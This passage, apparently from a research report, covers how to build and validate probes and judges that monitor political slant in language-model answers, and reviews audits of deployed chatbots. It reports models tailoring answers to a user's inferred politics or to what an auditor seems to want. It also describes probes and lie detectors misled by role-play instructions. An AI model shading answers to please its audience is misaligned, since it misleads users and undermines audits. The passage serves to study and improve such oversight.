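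The team then placed both answers under the same character's instructions. One probe's AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.328 and another's from 0.862 to 0.438, both worse than guessing. These probes had apparently relied more on the instructions, or on whether the answer followed them, than on whether the answer was true. Two other probes' scores barely changed, so the problem depends on how the probe is trained. A political version of the test would put a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer under the same partisan character and check whether the probe still ranks them correctly.

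The user's own politics can also make the probe reading and the text disagree. If a user writes "As a proud union organiser, I'd like to know how strike pay works" and gets a neutral explanation, the tweet probe could still score it as left-leaning, because Tam fitted the probe to identify the party of whoever wrote the text the model was reading. In a chat, that person is the user. Tam argues that language models infer the user's politics and adapt to them. If so, the signal could persist while the model writes its answer.

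The answer itself may also lean toward the user. Before collecting data, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues registered the hypothesis that prompts built on one side's premises would bring answers closer to that side's position. A score that moves with the user's politics may therefore be a false alarm or a correct warning, and only reading the answer can show which.

### Correcting the offset with mirrored pairs

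An operator can estimate a constant offset from mirrored pairs of texts, which argue opposite sides of the same topic with equal force and in the same format. If b is the offset and g is the strength of the political signal, the left text scores b − g and the right text scores b + g. The offset is the average of the two scores, and the signal is half the difference.

Suppose the left text scores −0.1 and the right text 0.5, so the left text looks almost neutral and the right text looks strongly slanted. The offset is (−0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.2 and the signal is (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3. Subtracting the offset gives −0.3 and 0.3, which are equally far from zero. A balanced text in the same format that scored 0.2 now scores zero.

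Real scores are noisy, so the operator would average over many pairs. It would also need separate pairs for each common format, as these invented figures show:

| Format | Left text | Right text | Offset | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paragraphs | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Numbered list | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Casual chat | −0.25 | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0.10 |

If the operator subtracted the numbered-list offset from every reading, the right-leaning text in plain paragraphs would fall from 0.30 to 0.10, and the left-leaning text would fall to −0.50. In casual chat, the signal is only 0.10 even with the right offset, so a threshold of 0.2 would miss slant that it would catch in a list. The operator could use a lower threshold for casual chat, but noise would cause more false alarms.

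Subtracting a constant of 0.169 from the chat version's scores in Tam's study would leave them ranging from −0.18 to about 0.22. The average tweet from each party lies 0.083 from the midpoint between the parties. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the prompts would still be further from the centre than the average partisan tweet, even though Tam judged all the answers balanced.

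The method also depends on the two texts being equally partisan. Suppose the true offset is 0.2 but the right text is twice as partisan as the left one, with signals of 0.4 and −0.2. The texts would score 0.6 and 0. Because the calculation assumes they are equally partisan, it would put the offset at 0.3, and every balanced answer would score −0.1 after correction instead of 0. People from both sides would have to agree that the texts in each pair are equally partisan before an operator relied on them.

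Even with a perfect offset, a score of zero would be ambiguous. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) examined how two small open models represent left, centre and right texts about globalisation and the economy. The texts were ordered from left to right along one main direction, but the centre texts also formed a dense band running across it. A left–right probe does not measure differences along that band. A zero could come from a moderate opinion, a sentence with no political content, or a passage that gives the probe little information.

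### Errors that the correction cannot remove

Comparing mirrored left and right texts cancels only the effects that both texts share. A numbered format, for example, raises both scores, so its effect cancels. Quotations, politicians' names, role-play and the user's politics usually differ between the two texts, and the calculation counts their effects as slant. Two fair summaries, one of a left-wing speech and one of a right-wing speech, could score −0.1 and 0.5. The correction would subtract their average, 0.2, from each score, and the resulting −0.3 and 0.3 would make both summaries look slanted.

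To separate such an effect from slant, researchers have to vary the two independently. Here is an invented example for the user's politics, with the offset already removed:

| | Left-leaning answer | Right-leaning answer |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning user | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Right-leaning user | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If the researchers tested only users who received answers from their own side, the scores would be −0.3 and 0.3, and the answer would appear to move the score by 0.3 in either direction. The full table shows that the answer moves the score by only 0.1 in either direction and the user moves it by 0.2. A left-leaning answer to a right-leaning user therefore gets a positive score, and the monitor would wrongly label it right-leaning.

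One remedy is to score the finished answer again after a neutral prompt, without the user's message or the role-play instructions. This would remove most of their direct influence on the score, but the model would have to process the answer twice, which would reduce the compute the probe saves. It would not help with quotations, because they are part of the answer.

Better training data could help with all of these errors. von Klinski and colleagues trained a lie detector partly on questions whose instructions demanded the wrong answer, so that following instructions no longer meant telling the truth. Its AUC was 0.976 when true and false answers were given under the same character's instructions. Gupta and colleagues recommend matching examples on topic, length, tone and style, and adding harmless examples that look like the target. For a slant probe, the harmless examples would include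 fair summaries of partisan speeches, which raters had judged neutral, and answers that lean against the user's politics.

Builders can only correct for the errors they think of. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, an existing lie detector scored nearly perfectly on all three tests that von Klinski and colleagues designed for specific misleading cues, but its AUC was only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a character's instructions. A slant probe could also pass every check in this section and still fail on ordinary answers, so its builders would also have to compare its scores with people's ratings of the text.

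## Human ratings and automated judges as the test of a slant monitor

The natural way to test a probe's scores is to compare them with readers' ratings of the same answers, but these ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and readers disagree. Researchers therefore often replace the readers with a language model or a trained classifier. These automated judges also need checking, because a probe may agree with a biased judge only because it shares the judge's bias.

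### What readers perceive

The largest set of ratings comes from a 2025 survey by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that the researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of the answers, or about 18 per person. Participants compared anonymised answers against each other, so their opinion of Elon Musk, for example, could not affect how they rated xAI's Grok.

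On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven companies. Respondents perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's. Average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

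The death penalty question shows what respondents were reacting to. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba said that the US should abolish the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. The answer left out victims' families and the possibility of deterrence, and respondents rated it as left-leaning. A Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and said that there was no consensus, and respondents rated its answer as neutral.

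In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round of ratings covering major models released by late summer 2025. Respondents now rated Grok the most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only model they did not rate as noticeably left-leaning. Companies have since replaced these models, so the rankings may not hold for today's chatbots.

The researchers also tried telling the model to be neutral. This reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans, and respondents thought the new answers were better. The new answers also used more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides", so it is unclear whether respondents noticed fairer arguments or only more cautious vocabulary. Researchers could find out by adding such words to a one-sided answer and asking new people to rate it. If the ratings moved towards neutral, readers would be judging tone, and a probe that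 matched their ratings would be wrong in the same way.

### When partisans disagree or the facts favour one side

In the later round, Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in every major model. A panel's average rating therefore depends on its party mix. If Republicans place an answer at −0.4 and Democrats place it at 0.4, a panel split evenly between the parties would average zero, but one that was 70% Republican would average −0.16.

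Averaging each party's ratings separately is safer. If both parties place an answer on the left, the label "left-slanted" doesn't depend on the panel's partisan mix. Monitor builders can mark an answer as contested when the parties place it on opposite sides, and exclude it from error counts. The survey suggests that the parties agree often enough for this to work, though they will probably disagree more on single answers than they did on the averages for whole companies.

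The later round gives some evidence that people can agree with an answer and still call it slanted. Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers higher in quality than other people did, and Democrats did the same for Democratic-slanted ones. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a perceived slant.

Perceived slant is a worse standard when evidence settles the question. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Musk's tweeting of memes had harmed society more, and Gemini left it to each person to decide. That answer was even-handed but absurd. Hall says in Harrison's article that users may see a factually wrong answer as neutral, and that even a matter-of-fact tone might seem biased.

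A probe trained on raw ratings of perceived slant could learn to flag accurate statements that one party dislikes. Builders could reduce this risk by having one group check accuracy and another rate slant. They would then need a written rule for accurate answers that raters from one party call slanted.

### Ten annotators and 21 essays

Kim and colleagues used a much smaller panel of ten US residents, recruited through the survey platform CloudResearch. Three were Democrats, four were independents and three were Republicans. The panel rated a random sample of 21 essays by Llama-2 on a seven-point scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal.

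GPT-4o's ratings of the same essays had an intraclass correlation of 0.91 and a rank correlation of 0.952 with the panel's averages. The intraclass correlation reaches 1 only if the two sets of ratings are identical, so it also falls when a judge consistently rates too far to one side. Kim and colleagues took this agreement as enough evidence to have GPT-4o rate all 1,134 essays in their steering experiment.

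With only 21 essays, the true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.79 to 0.96. Even 0.79 would be respectable, but these essays were probably easy to rate. Most of the essays in the experiment came from models that the team had steered left or right, often strongly, so many had an obvious slant.

The same judge would agree less with people on milder essays. An intraclass correlation of 0.91 means that about 91% of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between essays and 9% from error. If the real differences between ordinary essays were a third as large, their variance would be a ninth as large, and with the same amount of error the correlation would fall to about 0.53.

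The small panel has other limits. Three people cannot represent a party, and Kim and colleagues report only how well GPT-4o matched the average rating of all ten panelists. The panel saw none of the essays by Mistral and Vicuna, which made up two thirds of those GPT-4o later rated. Kim and colleagues also asked GPT-4o about "the political ideology of the writer", so an essay that omits one side's best arguments without stating an opinion could still get a middle rating.

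The panel's ratings therefore support the modest claim that GPT-4o can tell clearly liberal Llama-2 essays from clearly conservative ones. They do not test the probe as a monitor, because Kim and colleagues did not compare these ratings with the probe's token scores. Kim and colleagues recommend that researchers using their methods keep checking automated ratings against human ones.

### Language models as judges

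Larger studies also find that text judges can match human ratings, but the agreement varies a lot with the material. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), GPT-4o scored TV news segments on a scale where 20 stood for explicit advocacy against conservative politicians and 80 for presenting a Democratic policy as an unfair burden on taxpayers. Its scores correlated at 0.92 with the average scores of three trained research assistants, and it agreed with the assistants about as well as they agreed with each other.

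Text judges matched human raters much less closely in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), where the texts were answers to users who had revealed both their identity and their opinion. The average score of three judges correlated at 0.626 with the average of three human raters, so it accounted for about 39% of the variation in the human ratings. The researchers chose this condition because the judges agreed least with each other there, but a slant monitor would have to score answers to such users every day.

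High overall agreement between judges can also hide poor agreement on a particular topic. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that two judges' stance scores correlated at 0.923 across 16,076 answers but at only 0.400 on gun control. The judges also sorted answers into categories and agreed least often on climate change. Most of their disagreements there were about whether stating the scientific consensus as fact counts as taking a position. More capable judges would not necessarily settle that question, because the answer depends on the definition of slant.

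Automated judges can have political biases. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models label news articles by political leaning. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they recognised 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones. If a monitor's builders treated such labels as correct, an accurate probe would appear to miss left-wing slant in neutral answers, and refitting it to the labels would make the probe less accurate.

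*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends checking a judge's errors separately for each class of text, on a sample with trusted labels. Overall accuracy can hide poor performance on one class. Suppose 80% of answers are neutral, 10% lean left and 10% lean right. A judge that correctly labels 95% of the neutral answers and 90% of the left-leaning ones, but only 50% of the right-leaning ones, would still be 90% accurate overall.

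An author label can also change a judge's score. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) compared judges' scores for identical texts with different author labels. Claude scored one text 0.77 higher when the label credited a rival model. Depending on the judge, only 19% to 62% of the bias persisted from one document to the next. A fixed correction would therefore leave much of the bias in place, so hiding the author's name is better.

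Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had three automated judges from different developers score each answer without being shown which model wrote it or which wording of the question the model had received. They used the median of the three scores and had people check a subset. A median limits the influence of one odd judge, but it does not help if all three lean the same way.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) examines whether models treat countries differently in international conflicts. The researchers used Claude as the judge and tested no Anthropic models, so Claude never scored its own family. They then had a second judge, GLM-4.7, rescore every pair of answers, repeated the scoring with the countries' identities masked, and asked two people to rate 50 pairs without seeing the judges' assessments. The two judges ranked the models consistently, and masking the countries changed little.

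Even a careful automated judge may rate answers differently from the public. Hall said in May 2025 that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately, and he later reported in a post that models' grades often differ from Americans' ratings of the same answers. These findings are compatible with the good results on TV news, where the judge was compared with trained assistants following a coding guide rather than with ordinary readers. A monitor's builders have to decide which group the judge should match, then test it against that group's ratings.

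Osman and colleagues had people check their automated judge's labels for models' replies to politicians' posts. The judge was right on 31 of 35 direct replies and 28 of 35 comments on quoted posts. With so few cases, its true accuracy on the comments could be between about 64% and 90%.

### Trained text classifiers

A cheaper judge is a small language model trained to sort texts by political leaning. PoliticalBiasBERT, which labels news articles as left, centre or right, is a popular example. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, tested it and eight other models on 12 collections of American political texts. They report F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a classifier misses texts in a category or puts the wrong ones there. Guessing among three equally common categories gives about 33.

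| Texts | PoliticalBiasBERT's F1 score |
|---|---|
| The news articles used to train it | 57 |
| Political podcast descriptions | 26 |
| Short statements by GPT-4 | 22 |
| Longer statements by GPT-4 | 38 |

The two collections written by GPT-4 are the closest to the text a slant monitor would process, and the classifier did badly on both. The podcast descriptions and the longer statements include no centrist texts, so any "centre" label there counted as an error. The short statements cover all three categories, so this cannot explain the 22 on them.

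Researchers nevertheless use this classifier on text written by language models. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) had two small models write news stories from headlines and used PoliticalBiasBERT to label the stories. They then looked for the words in each headline that led to right-leaning stories. News stories suit the classifier better than chat answers would, but the method still depends on sufficiently accurate labels. Without them, some of the words identified may affect the classifier's label without affecting the story's slant.

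More varied training data helps, but only to a degree. Volf and Simko trained a new classifier on ten of the collections, and it averaged 87 on unseen texts from those collections. When they left one collection out of training and tested on it, the average was 66. Scores for the left-out collections ranged from 42 for a set of short news texts to 96 for GPT-4's longer statements, so a good result on one new kind of text did not guarantee a good result on another.

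Volf and Simko also cite an earlier study by Cohen and Ruths, in which classifiers were over 90% accurate on tweets by politicians and politically vocal users but barely 65% accurate on tweets by regular users. This finding is relevant to Tam's probe, which was trained on politicians' tweets.

Text classifiers are more competitive when trained on the right material. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports that a classifier trained to label the stance of models' answers significantly outperformed the same kind of classifier without that training.

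### A validation procedure

These results suggest eight steps for testing a slant probe. Each guards against a different way a poor monitor could look good.

| Step | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Define slant in writing before anyone rates an answer | Raters and builders count different things, such as a plain statement of scientific consensus |
| 2. Collect the monitored model's own answers | The probe works on names, tweets or steered essays but not on ordinary answers |
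| 3. Have a politically balanced panel rate them blind | Ratings reflect the raters' party, the model's brand or the probe's score |
| 4. Hold out whole topics, languages and time periods | The probe has learned which side usually talks about a subject |
| 5. Compare error rates on left-slanted and right-slanted answers | The monitor is harsher on one side |
| 6. Include neutral, quoted and requested-slant controls | The probe reacts to a topic, to someone else's words or to what the user asked for |
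| 7. Compare the probe with a text-only classifier | The probe adds nothing to what the words already reveal |
| 8. Repeat the tests after each model update | The weights, offset or thresholds no longer fit |

The answers in step 2 should come from prompts that resemble real use, with no steering and no instruction to take a side. An instruction to write slanted text is also an unreliable label. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025), people identified the intended bias in only 75% of the articles that models were told to slant. In the rest, either the model failed to produce the bias or the readers failed to see it. In both cases, readers' ratings are a better guide to the text than the instruction.

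Random sampling is inefficient if slant is rare. If 1% of a model's answers lean left and the builders need 290 of them, they would have to rate about 29,000 answers. It is more efficient to oversample answers that the probe or a text judge scored as extreme, add a random sample of the rest, and weight the results to match ordinary traffic. The random sample is essential because a panel that rated only flagged answers could not find slanted answers that had not been flagged.

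*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used such a design to check a classifier of users' political messages against a stratified sample of 3,000 messages that people had labelled. The comparison showed that the classifier's first screen missed very few political messages and that most of the remaining errors were false positives.

For step 3, the number of raters per answer matters as much as the number of answers. If r is the reliability of one person's rating, the reliability of an average of k people is

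k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If the correlation between two raters' scores is 0.4, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.67, and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.87. Since the monitor's builders need a separate average for each party, ten Democrats and ten Republicans per answer would be a reasonable target, and three of each would be too few. The raters should not see the model's name or the probe's score, and they should rate uneven coverage and stated opinion separately.

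Step 4 requires removing every answer on a topic from the probe's training data, then testing the probe on that topic alone. A new language needs its own panel, since American Democrats and Republicans cannot stand in for Turkish or French voters. Testing on later events helps show whether a monitor relies on familiar names and slogans. The TV news researchers checked GPT-4o in a similar way, comparing its agreement with people on segments aired before and after its training data ended.

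Step 5 needs a large sample. Suppose a monitor misses 20% of left-slanted answers and 30% of right-slanted ones. The builders would need about 290 answers of each kind to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference. The mirrored pairs that correct the offset can't replace these answers, because researchers write the pairs and may make them easier to classify than real answers.

The controls in step 6 should be answers whose correct result is clear, such as a plain account of a senator's education or a fair summary of a partisan speech. To account for requested slant, the builders need to label both how strong the slant is and whether the user asked for it.

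Step 8 applies to the judge as well as to the probe. Companies update and retire the models that researchers use as judges, so a score from this year's judge may not mean the same as one from last year's. Researchers can test each new judge on a fixed set of answers with human ratings. That set isn't enough to test the probe after an update to the monitored model, because the model's new answers may differ from the old ones in style and slant.

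### Why the text-only comparison is decisive

Unlike a probe, a text classifier needs only the finished answer, so an outside auditor can run it on ChatGPT or Claude and compare different models on one scale. If the classifier predicts readers' ratings as well as the probe does, there is little reason to build the probe.

Running a probe takes little compute, but this is only a small advantage here because small text classifiers also take little. The probe's early scores are of limited use for slant. For most operators, a probe is therefore worth using only if it improves accuracy.

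Comparing the two accuracies is not enough to settle this. Here are two invented cases in which the figures are correlations with a panel's ratings on topics left out of training:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier alone | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Probe alone | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Correlation between their scores | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Best combination of the two | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The probe is equally accurate in both cases. In case A, it mostly repeats the text classifier's information, so adding it barely helps. In case B, the probe and the classifier make different mistakes, so combining them corrects many errors. Cunningham and colleagues' weapons probe was closer to case B, but a slant probe may not be.

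For a fair comparison, the builders should train the probe and the text classifier on the same rated answers and test them on the same held-out topics. Beating PoliticalBiasBERT on chat answers would prove little, because its F1 score was 22 on short statements by GPT-4. The comparison should also include a strong text judge that uses the same written definition of slant as the panel.

Another useful baseline is a probe on a different model. Researchers could feed the finished answers to a small open model, record its activations as it reads them, and fit a probe to those activations. This requires no access to the model that wrote the answers. If it worked as well as a probe on the original model's activations, those activations would add nothing useful, and outside auditors could use this method on any chatbot.

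A model's activations could contain a political lean that does not appear in the answer it wrote. Readers would not see that lean, so it should not count as slant in the answer. It could still help predict how the model will answer next time, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. To test this, researchers could score one answer with the probe, generate several new answers to the same prompt, and have a panel rate the new ones. The probe would be worth having if its score predicted those ratings better than the text of the first answer did.

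### The steps that remain undone

No published study appears to have tested a political slant probe with this full procedure, though several have done parts of it. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had a large panel rate anonymised answers and repeated this with newer models, but they did not use a probe. Kim and colleagues had a probe and a balanced panel, but used the panel only to check GPT-4o. Volf and Simko held out whole types of text, but to test classifiers that read text rather than probes. Tam compared probe scores with a chat model's answers, but did not report using a rating panel or a text classifier.

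The main missing evidence is therefore a comparison of a probe's scores with blind human ratings of a model's unsteered answers. The research also seems to lack error rates for each side, tests on quoted and requested slant, a comparison with text-only methods, and repeat tests after a model update.

A first test could use an existing model and would take little computing. A model's activations depend only on its weights and the text it has processed, so researchers can recompute them later by feeding the prompt and answer back into the same model. Polarization Research Lab has published the survey data for download, and Alibaba has released the weights of its Qwen models. Anyone with the exact prompts, answers and model versions could fit a probe to those models and compare its scores with people's existing ratings.

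A study could also start with Kim and colleagues' 270 unsteered essays on divisive topics. Having ten Democrats and ten Republicans rate each essay would take 5,400 ratings, about 3% of the number in the survey.

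## Audits of deployed chatbots: what they find and what a probe could add

Companies, journalists and researchers already audit deployed chatbots by rating their answers, but their results differ widely. OpenAI estimates that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT answers shows any sign of political bias, whereas The Washington Post found that 80% of the answers it got from an OpenAI model contained only left-leaning arguments. Much of the gap comes from which questions each group asked and what it counted. Anyone running a probe would face the same choices, and nobody has yet checked a slant probe against readers' ratings of ordinary answers.

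### Tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's 2025 evaluation has five questions on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question begins "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control".

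OpenAI's grader penalises five kinds of bias: expressing personal opinions, covering viewpoints unevenly, dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political language, and declining political questions without good reason. Bias scores run from 0 to 1. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and about 30% less bias in the newer GPT-5 models. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones.

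OpenAI then applied the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all answers showed signs of bias. The total includes the many answers that have nothing to do with politics. The estimate also depends on how high a score counts as a sign of bias, and OpenAI does not state the cut-off it used. It had to choose one above zero because even the reference answers it wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

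If the grader had wrongly flagged one answer in 1,000, OpenAI would have measured a rate of about 0.1% or more. The grader must therefore raise extremely few false alarms, but a grader that rarely flags anything may also miss mild slant. OpenAI does not report the grader's miss rate or the sample size. Even if the grader flagged nothing, OpenAI would need a sample of about 30,000 answers to rule out a rate above 0.01% with 95% confidence. The evaluation also leaves out web search, where the choice of sources could introduce slant.

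Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite political sides. One request might ask for help defending Democratic healthcare policy and the other for help defending Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges whether the two answers match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair would score badly if one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points.

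Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on this measure, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic ran Claude with its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each chat, which in Claude's case ask for even-handedness. It ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic notes that system prompts can change the results noticeably, so this difference may explain some of Claude's lead over GPT-5.

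GPT-5 graded a sample of the same pairs and agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because the six models' scores average about 90%, and two graders who each labelled a random 90% of pairs as even-handed would agree on 82% of them.

The two graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and disputed. Claude marked such pairs down because the vague answer had not done what the user asked. A probe would probably make the same mistake as GPT-5, since a vague answer contains little political text to score.

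### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026, The Washington Post asked six chatbot models political questions. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and took an exclusively right-leaning position just once. For example, it backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers. Arya, which the social media platform Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, did so in half of its answers.

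Four companies had a model in both Anthropic's test and the Post's:

| Company | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test | Only left-leaning arguments in the Post's test |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |

The companies are in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Google's models also came out close to neutral in the survey of Americans that Harrison describes. So the tests rank the chatbots somewhat similarly by balance, but give completely different results for how balanced each one is.

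The ranking of the models in the middle is uncertain. Every percentage in the Post's column matches a whole number out of 30, so the Post may have asked each model only about 30 questions. In that case, Grok and Claude differ by one answer, and Claude's true rate, reported as 43%, could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 61%.

Counting sides also rewards balance on some questions where many readers would not want it. When the Post asked whether the US should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Decoder objects that the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so demanding both sides would distort the answer.

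### How one chatbot can do well and badly

Many of Anthropic's prompts tell the model to argue for a position or write a persuasive essay, so a model that argues equally well for each party gets a high score even though each essay is one-sided. The Post's questions, at least those The Decoder mentions, ask what ought to happen and leave the model to decide which arguments to include. A model could write equally good essays for both parties on request and still answer every open question from the left. Claude Opus 4.7's 95% in April and Claude Opus 4.8's 43% two months later may therefore both be accurate.

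OpenAI's 0.01% is harder to reconcile with the Post's 80%. If 2% of ChatGPT's traffic is political, fewer than 0.01% of all answers would be fewer than 0.5% of the political ones, still far below 80%. Both figures could be right if people rarely ask ChatGPT the kind of question the Post asked. If 80% of the answers to such questions are one-sided, the questions would have to make up less than one message in 8,000. That is conceivable, because people may mostly ask for facts, summaries or help with writing. But a stricter definition of balance at the Post, or a laxer cut-off for bias at OpenAI, would explain the gap just as well.

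The model versions differ too. OpenAI published its estimate when GPT-5 was new, and the Post tested GPT-5.5 eight months later. By September, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presented Claude Fable 5.1, the Claude models in both tests were out of date. An audit result applies only to one version with one set of instructions, so auditors have to repeat the test often, which makes methods that need few resources appealing.

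### Answers that depend on who is asking

All of these tests report one figure per model, as though everyone got the same answers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested that assumption by changing only the identity the asker claimed. They gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, multiple-choice questions from the Political Compass Test and two Pew Research Center question sets, and collected 30,990 responses.

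For most of the Pew questions, the researchers knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered, so they could measure whether a model answered more like one party or the other. On the 500 questions that divide the parties most, the models were closer to Democrats 70% to 77% of the time. When the researchers put the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" before each question, the share fell to between 14% and 43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. With "a progressive Democrat" in the sentence instead, the share rose to between 85% and 93%.

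Törnberg and Schimmel think the models already answer as if the questioner leans left. When they gave no identity and asked which option the questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. When they asked who was probably asking, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. If they are right, part of the leftward lean that auditors measure comes from the models fitting their answers to what an auditor would want to hear.

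Another result in the same paper counts against that explanation. Törnberg and Schimmel also put the 30 most partisan questions to the models with the questioner introduced as an ordinary American, as a student, or as a retiree. Answers to the student barely differed from the default. Answers to the other two moved to the right by about 0.03 on the researchers' distance scale, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. If the lean came mainly from a guess that a liberal academic was asking, a retiree should have received noticeably different answers. Anonymous members of the public apparently get much the same lean as auditors.

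It is also unclear whether the models were adapting to a listener or obeying an instruction. A model could easily take "As a conservative Republican" to mean that it should answer as one. Törnberg and Schimmel argue against the instruction explanation because the models with the strongest left lean moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80. But the correlation fits both explanations, since models that simply switched to a conservative voice would all end up in about the same place, and those that started further left would move further to get there.

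The large shifts are real either way, but they occurred on multiple-choice questions. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* covers open-ended answers. In that study, 13 models commented on short news reports, with and without a label giving the user's political type, such as "Committed Conservatives". Three automated judges scored the comments from −10 (left) to 10 (right). The label alone moved every model toward the side it implied, by up to 9 points for right-leaning users and 7 for left-leaning ones.

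The judges also marked faults in each answer. When the model knew only the user's political type, the share of answers that left out one side's facts rose from 9% to 20%. When the user stated an opinion but no identity, the share rose to 28%. Most answers to users whose political type was given still had no such fault, even where the score had moved, so an auditor who reads one answer at a time could pass a set of answers that differ systematically between conservatives and progressives. The system prompt tells the model that it is writing for a user with this background, which makes adaptation likely.

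Models also reacted differently to the two kinds of information. Llama 3.3 70B's answers shifted little when it was given only the label, but a lot when the user expressed a view. Kimi K2.5's answers shifted more than almost any other model's in response to the label, but leaned slightly away from users' stated opinions. An audit that varied only one kind of information would rank these models wrongly.

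### ChatGPT's memory before the midterms

Few users state their politics, but a chatbot with memory may have learned them from earlier conversations. Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project measured how memory affected ChatGPT's answers between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the US midterm elections. The team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, who installed a browser extension that asked election questions through their own accounts. The extension asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off in every account. The team warns that the published results are preliminary and may change.

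ChatGPT's answers to the same question can vary, so the team asked everything twice in each setting. For example, if one user's answers score −1 and −0.5 with memory on, and 0 and 0.5 with it off, the four possible gaps between an answer with memory and one without average 1. The two answers within each setting differ by 0.5, which is ordinary random variation, so memory accounts for the remaining 0.5.

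Across all users and questions, this excess was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale from −3 to +3. Answers moved toward the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote, both with memory on. Sources and tone hardly changed, so the team attributes the difference to what the answers emphasised.

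Although this average is small, some individual answers changed a lot. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate, and the judges rated the answer −3. For the Ohio Republican who asked about drug costs, memory moved the rating from −1.5 to 0. That answer became more balanced as it moved toward the user's party, so answers that shift toward the user do not always become less neutral.

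The Princeton effect is far smaller than Törnberg and Schimmel's, but it is the better guide to ordinary use. It comes from the actual product, with whatever ChatGPT had inferred about real people, while Törnberg and Schimmel used a blunt declaration and the questions most likely to show a difference. The Princeton result could still underestimate the effect of personalisation, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. The 160 participants also may not be typical, since they were willing to let researchers use their accounts.

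### False alarms when slant is rare

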